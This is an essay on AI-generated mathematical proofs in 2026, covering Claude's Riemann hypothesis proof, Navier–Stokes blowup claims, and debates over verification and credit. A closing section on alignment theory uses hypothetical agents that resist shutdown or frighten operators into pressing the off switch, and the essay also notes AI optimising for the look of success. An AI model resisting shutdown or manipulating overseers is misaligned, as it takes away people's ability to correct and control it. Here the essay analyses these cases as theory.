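The proof has some value even if nobody understands it, because the many published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. A simple example is the bound of 1.1 million on the error in the logarithmic integral's estimate of the number of primes below a trillion.

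Many of the conditional theorems need more than Riemann's original statement. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes by their remainders, for example to separate primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 from those that leave 3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about the zeros of all these functions. Alpöge says that his method proves it and that he has formalised that proof too. However, the joint certification covers only the classical hypothesis (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*, 2026).

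Some theorems depend on a further extension of the Riemann hypothesis. Dividing the powers of 2 by 5 leaves every nonzero remainder (2, 4, 3 and 1), but dividing them by 7 leaves only 2, 4 and 1. Emil Artin conjectured that infinitely many primes behave like 5. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming that the Riemann hypothesis also holds for the zeta functions of certain number fields. Alpöge expects to prove this extended version "with more time" but has not claimed it yet. Artin's conjecture therefore does not follow from either the certified theorem or the generalized one.

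In other cases mathematicians have already found a way to do without the hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the proof that it works depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a fast test that needs no such assumption. A proof of the generalized hypothesis would make Miller's result unconditional, but mathematicians already have a fast, reliable test.

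### A proof that nobody has mastered

Alpöge's note gives only a rough idea of how the proof works. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero at least m times at every solution, there are at most D/m solutions.

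Stepanov used derivatives to check that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no useful counterpart to a derivative. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Each lift is supposed to replace one repetition. He says Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces this passage, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

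This account is provisional. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge based his description of Claude's steps on a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". However, early readers also described the main idea as carrying methods over from polynomials to whole numbers.

If that description is accurate, the proof may well contain the kind of connection Tao had in mind. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone" (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). The checkers have established only that the proof is correct.

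It is also unclear how much the proof draws on OpenAI's October result. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. Yet Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the new proof was "completely different" from OpenAI's, in which people had found many familiar ideas. If Alpöge did build on OpenAI's result, that result has already been useful to someone.

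Maynard was "super excited" that the problem had been solved and expected the proof to lead to great understanding, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Tao seems to have been more critical. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." If the quotation is accurate, it describes what people had learned within days of the release, and they may learn more later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

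An earlier proof of his gives some idea of how that might happen. In August he and Claude produced a manuscript on a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947, whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which would let one describe every small piece of the sphere with three complex numbers so that the descriptions fit together smoothly. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found the manuscript too poorly written to check quickly. Boris Alexeev then formalised a version of the statement, and Phillip Engel wrote a clearer account after doing enough of the calculations to convince himself. Engel already expects mathematicians to generalise the construction. But in that case people had a 108-page text to start from.

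### What the proof shows about Claude

Claude's contribution is hard to separate from Alpöge's. Alpöge had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has not released his prompts or said how much computing he used. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The result is therefore strong evidence of what an expert can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

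On the other hand, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test years in advance, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked it after the fact because its model happened to solve it. Mowshowitz makes this observation in response to the concern that AI was solving famous problems that had turned out to be easy for it. The proof also came sooner than people expected. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus put the likely date at 2035, and in October Tao had suggested perhaps 2050.

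### Masullo's unfinished draft

Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Masullo is trying to prove the hypothesis for Hecke L-functions. These include Dirichlet's functions and the zeta functions that Hooley needed, so a complete proof would establish more than Alpöge has claimed.

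The draft is not a complete proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound. Masullo himself said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission".

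Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate and had been reading the draft for months, called it credible and without major gaps. He also called it "completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. Conrad is not a neutral judge of either work, though his complaint about Alpöge doesn't depend on whether Masullo is right. He said he and Masullo would normally have corrected the draft before showing it to anyone, but feared that silence would leave people thinking creative mathematics now required AI.

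Masullo's argument may still be significant if he can complete it, even though Alpöge's proof came first. It would cover a larger family of functions, and Conrad says it takes a completely different approach. Readers might also find it easier to learn from a text that a person wrote and understood. A Lean check cannot compare the proofs in these ways. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) points out that it cannot even settle whether two teams have found the same proof.

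### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under its own motion, pressure, internal friction and any outside force. A solution "blows up" if the flow starts out smooth and the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so blowup would mean that the equations stop describing them properly.

OpenAI announced a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup on 8 September, for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Port says in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

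Kakaes described this as resolving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, whereas Liu stresses that it is not the unforced Millennium Problem. They could disagree because Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem lets a proof of blowup include an outside force, provided the force is smooth and fades quickly enough, while a proof that solutions always stay smooth may assume there is no force. A forced blowup can therefore satisfy the wording of the prize problem. But it does not answer the question people usually have in mind, which is whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

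Without the conditions on the force, the problem is trivial. One can write down almost any flow, including one whose speed becomes infinite at noon, and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. That force will normally become infinite at noon too. The difficulty is to make the flow blow up while the force stays smooth. If a formal statement required the force to be smooth only before noon, Lean would accept the trivial example as a proof, even though it reveals nothing new about fluids.

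This mistake is an invented example, and critics are not known to have found it in OpenAI's work. But Liu reports that people did dispute whether OpenAI's formal statement matched the informal one. Alpöge avoided that kind of dispute because Mathlib already had an agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method they were using. He also said OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

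OpenAI may have had a hint even if it used none of their ideas. It began its run on 1 September, the day after a cryptic post by Alpöge that people at OpenAI took as a sign that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. Knowing that someone else has succeeded is a reason to keep going, and under Gowers's way of measuring difficulty, that knowledge would count as a useful hint if it also suggested looking for blowup.

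On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also posted a proof with Buckmaster that blowup can occur with no outside force. This is the stronger theorem, because an unforced example is also a forced one in which the force is zero. Their earlier September result was about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. By late November the three results stood as follows:

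| Result | Who announced it | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup for Euler with a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | Verified in Lean |
| Blowup for Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI, September | Lean proof, but critics disputed the formal statement |
| Blowup for Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | Lean library of about 600,000 lines, with no independent check |

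The most important of the three statements has the least secure proof. Liu says that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part of the November proof. If their Lean library assumes numerical bounds from that part, checking the library would show only that blowup follows from those bounds.

Another prize problem has been divided in a similar way. It asks mathematicians to show that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a positive mass. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* lists an existence proof among the results announced on 26 October. That result could be important, but it does not establish the mass gap, which is half of the prize problem.

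### Whether anyone will get the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, Alain Connes described the problems as "totally inaccessible to computers" when he explained the prizes that year.

The institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication and to win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute must wait at least two years after publication before considering an award. The rules allow it to divide the money among several people, but according to Port they do not mention AI. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

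Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says of Alpöge's case, "We haven't decided," in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He called the Riemann announcement historically significant and said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". As of December, no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof, so the two-year wait has apparently not begun.

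The Clay Mathematics Institute judged the Riemann hypothesis important when it chose it as a prize problem, so awarding the prize would not tell us more about its importance. The prize rules mainly guard against mistakes by giving other mathematicians time to find them, and the Lean checks already provide most of that protection. The requirement to publish may now matter more because it means someone will have to turn 17 million lines of Lean into an argument that other mathematicians can read.

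## Proposals for judging results when proofs are plentiful

In an August 2026 essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result but nobody who could explain the proof. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later. Tao asks readers to suppose that AI systems will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost. He does not argue that they will, because he thinks mathematicians would benefit from examining their goals whether or not it happens.

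### Tao's five stages

Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, understand the world, train students and create work of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually helped with the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, other people learned it, and eventually students met it in textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair guide to progress on the other goals.

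Tao expects this guide to fail because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI makes this more likely. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at scoring well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. AI companies also have a financial motive to pursue achievements they can count and advertise.

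Lean reduces the danger by rejecting proofs that only look correct. But a model can still find a correct proof that teaches nobody anything, and that proof still adds to the number of solved problems.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds whatever turns out to be missing. That goal alone would reward the false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regularly receive by email, so someone must also verify each proof. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone must explain it. An explanation achieves little until other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the most important results should become part of standard theory, often with a better proof than the original. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization. He expects work to pile up between the stages:

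| Stage | What may pile up waiting for it |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Open problems |
| Verifying it | Proofs that nobody has checked |
| Explaining it | Verified proofs with no readable account |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians | Readable papers with no referee |
| Canonicalization | Published results that nobody has fitted into standard theory |

Speeding up one stage can move the backlog to a later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems find 100 proofs a month, checkers verify 80, and authors explain 30. The backlog of verified but unexplained proofs grows by 50 a month. If better software lets the checkers verify all 100, that backlog grows by 70 a month, and people still understand only 30 new proofs. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and organising.

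AI systems may become much better at explaining proofs, but Tao thinks a text can be too polished. When a person writes a proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows readers where the difficulty was. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, writing frustrated notes on it. He came to understand how Bourgain thought and later sought out his papers.

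An AI system's records might also show readers where the difficulty was. In a thread about AI-written proofs (Zulip Chat Archive, *Discussion*, 2025), Eric Vergo pointed out that software can store every failed attempt, whereas people forget theirs. Tao replied that when he used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches by repeatedly revising programs, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the results. Timothy Chow objected that a record of every dead end can make a proof harder to follow. Companies may also publish too little of the record, as with the summary of the model's reasoning on Problem 1196.

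Tao's stages describe what should happen to a result, but not which results should go first. If authors can explain only 30 of 100 proofs, somebody has to choose which 30, usually before anyone can tell which techniques others will adopt.

### A talk as the test for publication

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

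Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails this test for now, because he admits he has not mastered the mathematics around it. But the proof has already made many conditional theorems unconditional, and other people can simplify it only because he released it. Similarly, Tao and others could explain the Jacobian counterexample within days because Alpöge had posted the formula. The rule makes sense for journals, but applying it to announcements too would delay the explanations that Tao wants.

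The computer proof of the four-colour theorem would probably pass. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, notes that no one could realistically read all the cases the computer checked. But Appel and Haken could explain why a finite list of cases was enough and how their program dealt with each one. An author can give a good talk without reading every line, as long as they understand how the parts fit together.

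Enayat also recalls a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated problem. Mathematicians would know which statements were true but would not get the methods, constructions and connections they normally learn from proofs. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean are more useful than an answer from PYTHIAGORA because they contain a proof whose ideas people may eventually extract.

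Tao's rule is hardest to defend for results with practical uses. In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis considers the equations that describe how to confine plasma, the hot gas in a fusion reactor. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing if this sped up the design of fusion power plants, even if people needed another century or two to understand the mathematics. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's rule would keep a verified but unexplained theorem about plasma out of the journals, though engineers could use it immediately. A public registry of verified proofs could hold it instead, with a note that nobody has explained it. Tao lists one such registry, Palomar, among the new projects he considers useful.

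Amateurs would also find the rule hard to follow. Tao reports that several people who submitted AI-generated proofs to Erdős problem sites said they were not qualified to check them. Price found expert co-authors for Problem 1196, but someone with a correct proof of an obscure conjecture may find no expert willing to help. The theorem would then go unpublished, although the experts' lack of interest would be some evidence that the theorem did not matter much.

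An author can also give an excellent talk on a trivial theorem. The rule helps to show whether an author understands a result, but someone still has to judge whether the result is significant.

### A stricter standard for AI-written proofs

The mathematician Emily Riehl proposed in 2025 that people should accept an AI-generated text as a proof only if it comes with a computer-checked formal proof. She deliberately set a higher standard than the one for human work. When people write proofs, they can often supply a missing step, and their theorems are often true even when the written argument contains a mistake. She did not think readers could assume the same of text from a language model.

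Chow agreed that mathematicians needed protection from plausible but faulty proofs, but he saw no clear line between human and AI work. He also worried that many authors would hide their use of a language model if admitting it meant months of work in Lean. Jason Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to admit it.

Tao's rule avoids this problem because it applies however the author found the proof. Riehl's proposal protects much better against errors, since a fluent speaker can give a convincing talk on a false theorem. Journals could combine the two, although formal proofs remain hard to produce in areas that Mathlib barely covers. Tao suggested that authors might formalise only the most delicate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual way.

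### Bessis against the theorem economy

Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, takes his main example from his own career. He considers his most innovative work to be a preprint he never submitted to a journal, especially two of its definitions. He later used one of them to solve a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The solution made his reputation, but he calls the self who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions.

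Bessis calls a system that mostly rewards theorems a "theorem economy". This system had two advantages. A proof is much easier to judge than a definition or an explanation, so hiring committees had less room for favouritism. And a person could rarely solve a major conjecture without first developing a useful concept, so the theorem was good evidence of such a concept. Bessis thinks AI has begun to break this connection by proving theorems without developing concepts that people can use.

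Bessis expects AI systems to do especially well on the "Overhang", his term for everything that would follow from combining published ideas. For example, one mathematician states a problem, another develops a concept for some other purpose, and a third gets the credit for noticing that the concept solves the problem. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, while a model can train on nearly all of them. Problem 281 is a small example of the Overhang, because two published theorems were enough to answer it. Bessis expects the Overhang to be gigantic but concedes that nobody can measure it.

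The reward for being first can also discourage the work that comes afterwards. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for finding the densest way to pack spheres in 8 dimensions, and for related work in 24. Mathematicians in the Lean community had spent years on a formal version of her proofs when Math Inc. announced its own in early 2026. Math Inc.'s version had about 200,000 lines and was not organised for others to reuse. According to Bessis, Math Inc. had drawn on the community's work, and its announcement left little credit for anyone who cleaned up the code. He expects formal mathematics to split into a library that people understand and a collection he calls "Mathslop", made up of theorems that are certainly true but that no human has understood.

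He wants mathematicians to tell the public plainly that theorems are a means to understanding. He also proposes an open-ended scale for AI, similar to the levels for self-driving cars, that would cover explaining, simplifying and inventing concepts as well as solving problems. An AI system that solved a whole batch of First Proof's questions might then be announced as having reached level 3 out of 10.

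Jiang and colleagues, who include Tao, prefer not to place different achievements on one scale. They would have researchers report six kinds of evidence about each result:

- whether the formal statement matches the intended problem
- what a person or computer has checked
- how the system worked and what resources it used
- whether other people can obtain and reproduce the work
- what humans contributed
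- how original and significant the result is, and who outside the project has reviewed it

A specialist learns much more from this list than from "level 3". But Bessis worries mainly about headlines, and few newspapers would print a six-part assessment.

One reader, a mathematics professor, replied to Bessis that his own colleagues cared less about theorems than about what each person brought to their community. A more serious difficulty is how to decide careers without relying on theorems. A young mathematician with no famous supporters can show a committee a correct proof, but will find it harder to show that their work has deepened other people's understanding. Bessis acknowledges that the old system protected mathematics from nepotism, but does not say how a new one would.

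### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026)* has far more formal support than either essay. A sixteen-person working group published it on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Gowers writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that over 3,000 people had signed it by late July.

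Many of its recommendations would give readers better evidence for judging a result. Authors should disclose the AI tools and computing resources they used, cite earlier work completely, and say when they cannot trace an idea's origin. Mathematical organisations should insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues. They might also require a human description of any central AI-generated argument. This is a weaker requirement than Tao's talk, because an author can describe an argument without being able to answer questions about it.

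The working group also feared that technology companies would lead mathematicians to choose questions because AI could handle them, rather than because experts thought they mattered. Commelin and colleagues, who organised the workshop behind the Declaration, suggest that mathematicians run their own benchmarks to show developers what the community values. The Declaration asks specialists to tell the public how deep, difficult and significant new results in their subfields are. Nine mathematicians had done this for the unit-distance disproof two weeks earlier, when OpenAI announced it. Most AI results will not attract that many experts, and the Declaration cannot require anyone to comment.

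Even careful attribution may not preserve credit for human work. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians usually cite the papers they rely on directly, but not those papers' own sources. Anyone who publishes an AI-generated theorem that uses a human one should cite the human, but if a later theorem uses only the AI-generated one, the human's name disappears from the references. The more AI-generated results there are in between, the more often this will happen.

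### Credit for humans only

The most disputed recommendation is that credit and responsibility should belong only to humans. The case for human responsibility is strong, because someone has to answer a referee's questions and correct or withdraw a faulty paper. Credit is harder to assign. The working group argues that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but does not replace it. This is true of the labour behind the literature on which companies train their models, but nobody can say which of thousands of earlier authors deserve credit for a particular step, and crediting whoever typed the prompt could be badly misleading.

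Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration but said it was already unrealistic to allow only human authors. On the newsletter siliconreckoner, a commenter asked one of the Declaration's framers whether a human author could cite an AI result, such as the unit-distance disproof, without violating the Declaration's spirit. Citing a result is separate from naming its author, and a journal could list only humans as authors while stating clearly that an AI system found the proof. Feng and colleagues proposed autonomy ratings that could be used to disclose the AI's role.

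Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop but has not signed the Declaration. He says this is not so much because he disagrees with it, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he broadly supports it. His greatest fear is that within a decade or two the literature will have grown enormously, with no community left that really understands it. Rules about authorship would do little to prevent this.

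### What institutions have changed

Institutions have mainly addressed the disclosure of AI use. The Declaration notes that by June 2026 many journals, publishers and professional organisations had guidelines for reporting it. The computer science section of arXiv went further. Chow wrote in November 2025 that it had recently begun rejecting review articles and position papers because language models made them too easy to produce. The policy applies only to those kinds of paper, so it does not limit the number of new proofs.

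*Mathematical Discourse*, a new kind of journal, publishes peer-reviewed videos of research talks, so its authors have to do roughly what Tao's rule requires.

Prize committees have some experience with proofs that are hard to inspect. Chow served on the Robbins Prize committee that considered a proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, a formula for counting certain symmetrical stacks of cubes. The proof depended on a file that ran only in Mathematica, a commercial program, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a missing component. The committee had reservations but awarded the proof the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute faces a harder decision about the Riemann hypothesis because the author says he does not fully understand the proof.

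People are still debating how hiring should change. The Declaration warns that universities may begin to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who cannot get the best systems or do not want to use them. At a panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Kontorovich said he was glad that mathematicians ignored citation statistics, which he considered almost unrelated to quality. But he admitted that a department then has to convince a dean who cannot understand the candidate's papers. If a long list of theorems stops being impressive, the dean will depend even more on experts' letters. *Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026) advises students to find out which tasks experts in their field expect AI to do, since that work may soon count for much less.

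### Less AI, or much more

Some mathematicians would rather limit AI than find better ways to sort its output. According to The Next Web, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who signed the Declaration, says he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Aougab does not tell students to avoid AI, but he rejects the idea that mathematics exists only to produce truths. If it did, he argues, society should give its resources to whatever produced the most truths, whether a person, a computer or a plank of wood. He considers mathematics a human practice by definition, like dancing, so he thinks machines could not take it over, but people could lose the chance to do it professionally.

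Limits on AI use are practical in some settings. Tao would tightly restrict it in the education of young mathematicians, because a correct answer to an exercise is useless if the student learned nothing from it. The maintainers of a library such as Mathlib can refuse code that nobody understands. But mathematicians cannot keep AI out of the subject altogether, because they cannot unlearn that the unit-distance conjecture is false.

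Others expect that AI will soon explain and select results in addition to finding them. On the Quanta panel, Strogatz predicted that AI systems would ask questions that mathematicians found interesting and would write better expositions than Martin Gardner, the best-known popular writer on mathematics. He thought people would keep their advantage in taste only in the short term. Vakil wanted evidence for such claims and offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years. Bessis expects machines to eventually surpass people at every part of mathematics, including canonicalization, but in April he rated their ability at that task barely above zero. Soon afterwards, GPT models suggested several remarks that Alexeev and colleagues kept in their paper on primitive sets, a modest sign of progress.

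If Strogatz is right, people may lose the motivation to become experts. In his essay *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, described by The Decoder, the mathematician Kirwin Hampshire dismisses the consolation that people could still write proofs for fun. He imagines an author in a library that already contains every possible masterpiece, where a librarian completes each story as soon as the author begins it. Twice, GPT-5.6 Pro solved at its first attempt a problem that Gowers had spent considerable time on, and he found the experience "not particularly pleasant". Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study is more relaxed. As a graduate student he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was, and he was happy to spend his life on it anyway.

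These feelings also matter for judging results. People learn to tell an important theorem from a routine one by spending years on a subject. If few do so, few will be able to check an AI system's assessment of a result.

### Whether AI can judge significance

An audience member at the Quanta panel asked whether anyone was trying to measure beauty, depth and connections, so that a mathematician facing hundreds of AI-generated proofs would know which to look at. Vakil did not think this could be mechanised, and he was rather pleased about it. Mathematicians argue over coffee about whether a theorem is impressive, and he did not believe that any theorem deserved "a 3.5 on the scale". Kontorovich said he had dismissed some results as uninteresting and later decided they were amazing breakthroughs.

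Simple signs such as age and fame would mislead a program, as Vakil's own example shows. A program that used them would rate Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, about as highly as Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are old, famous and easy to state. Vakil finds Fermat's problem far more interesting, because attempts to solve it opened up rich new questions in the nineteenth century and the final proof connected ideas that had seemed unrelated.

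An AI adviser could still be useful. Mathematicians disagree and change their minds, but they still have to decide what to read, and a model would help if it chose papers better than they do by relying on famous names. An experiment to test this should use papers that appeared after the model's training ended, because a model that has already read praise for a theorem may only be repeating it. The organisers would remove the authors' names and claims of importance, ask the model to rank the papers within a field, and seal the rankings. Specialists would rank the same papers separately. Several years later, the organisers could check both rankings against which papers' ideas mathematicians had used.

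Agreement with specialists would not be enough to show that a model judges significance well. Suppose two specialists, shown pairs of papers, agree 70% of the time on which matters more. A model that agrees with each of them 70% of the time could stand in for a third specialist, but all three might be poor at predicting which ideas people will use in ten years.

AI judges gave too much credit to NVIDIA's proofs of the two hardest olympiad problems. This is the closest evidence from the cases so far on whether AI can judge significance, and it is discouraging, because deciding whether a proof is correct should be easier than deciding whether it matters.

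Even a model that did well in such an experiment could become unreliable once people used its scores to decide careers. Vakil remarked on the panel that AI can improve at anything where it has a score to raise. Authors could have one model rewrite an abstract until another rated it highly, or generate whatever kind of theorem received high ratings. They would have much less reason to do this if mathematicians used the model only to choose what to read themselves.

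Tao would let journals use AI for narrower tasks, such as flagging submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, while human referees still decided what to accept. These faults are easier to define than a lack of significance, and an author who corrects them to get past the filter will usually improve the paper.

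## Judging alignment theory written by AI

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including the study of idealized agents. Theorists want guarantees that would hold for systems too capable to test safely. For example, they want to know when people can translate an AI system's concepts into their own, or when a person judging a debate between two AI systems will end up believing the truth.

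A theorem about idealized agents helps with alignment only if its definitions and assumptions fit real AI systems, whereas a theorem in number theory can matter simply because number theorists want the answer. Lean cannot check that fit, so a theorem can be worthless even when its formal statement matches the intended one.

### A theorem about an off switch

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent always picks the option it values most. It values carrying on with its task at 10 and being switched off at 0, so it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Its designers know these numbers and promise it a bonus of 11 for letting itself be switched off. Since 11 is more than 10, the agent agrees. In general, if carrying on is worth V and being switched off is worth S, any bonus above V − S is enough. The proof is one line long, and Lean would accept it.

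The theorem assumes that the designers know V and S exactly. But nobody writes down a modern AI system's goals as numbers. A company trains the system on huge amounts of text and feedback, and people must infer its goals from its behaviour, if it has stable ones. If the designers think V is 10 when it is 12, the agent turns down the bonus and resists. The theorem is still true, but people can't apply it to the systems they are worried about.

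A cautious designer might offer a bonus of 100. Suppose someone has proposed calling an agent "safe to shut down" if it never resists when its operators press the off switch. The agent with the bonus of 100 meets this definition, but it would much rather be off than on, so it has a reason to frighten its operators into pressing the switch. Showing that the definition admits this agent, which nobody would want, is a more useful result.

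This counterexample is as easy as the theorem, but it is more significant because anyone who was relying on the definition now has to change it. It also doesn't depend on what real systems are like, because a definition meant to cover every agent fails if it gives the wrong answer for one. A theorist could repair the definition by adding a condition that the agent must not try to cause its own shutdown. If the new definition held up, the counterexample would have been a minor correction. It would matter much more if every repair let in another bad agent, since that would suggest that the whole approach was wrong.

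### Natural latents

Public examples of AI-written theorems in alignment theory seem to be rare. There is no well-known case in the theory of debate between AI systems or in the work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for theoretical solutions to alignment. The clearest example is about "natural latents", an idea John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed.

A latent is a hidden quantity that an agent uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin thousands of times. The coin's bias is roughly a natural latent for the two sets of tosses, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one set from the other, and either set is enough to estimate the bias. *Natural Latents* aims to find out when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of another agent's, whichever latent the other agent uses. Such a guarantee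 could help people translate an AI system's concepts into their own. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the two agents make the same predictions about what they observe.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that any approximate natural latent can be replaced, with little loss of accuracy, by one that the observations almost completely determine. In the coin example, the replacement would be a rounded bias, because the tosses don't determine the last decimal places. In August 2025 they thought they had proved this. Two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them they were wrong, as Lorell (2025) reports in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

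In 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell had a Lean proof that the replacement's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's. This is a weak guarantee. If the original error is 0.001 bits, the theorem allows an error of 1.771 bits. When each observation is a single yes-or-no answer, a replacement that never changes already has an error of at most one bit, so the theorem adds nothing here. Other people, also using AI, soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, which would reduce the allowed error to 0.096 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2.

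Most of the people who judged the proof were among the few already working on the problem. One had written a Lean version of the conjecture without AI before Lorell's announcement, and later adapted the proof to fit it. This makes a misformalization unlikely. Another had spent weeks trying to get a similar proof from one of Anthropic's models before giving up, which is some evidence that the problem was hard.

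They were less impressed by the theorem's significance. Lorell had not written the proof out in prose or closely studied how it worked. One person who was trying to strengthen the result enjoyed the challenge but did not think it particularly important to the wider research programme. Several hoped that a proof with a constant near 2 would reveal more about why the theorem is true. The theorem also does not show whether the concepts inside a trained language model come close to being natural latents, which somebody would have to measure.

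Claude Opus 5 also contributed a small counterexample to a stronger theorem that one participant wanted. In that theorem, the replacement would separate the two observations at least as well as the original does, and its other errors would grow by at most a constant factor. In the counterexample, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. The latent reveals X with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. Someone who knows Y and then sees X gains only λ × h(q) bits of information about the latent, where h(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the copy is wrong.

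A replacement that never changes does not separate X from Y, so the stronger theorem rules it out. Any other replacement determined by X and Y has an error of at least h(q), which is 1/λ times as large. This ratio grows without limit as λ shrinks, so no constant factor is enough. The participant agreed and immediately started looking at a weaker version. The counterexample was far easier to understand than the Lean proof.

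### Which signs of importance carry over

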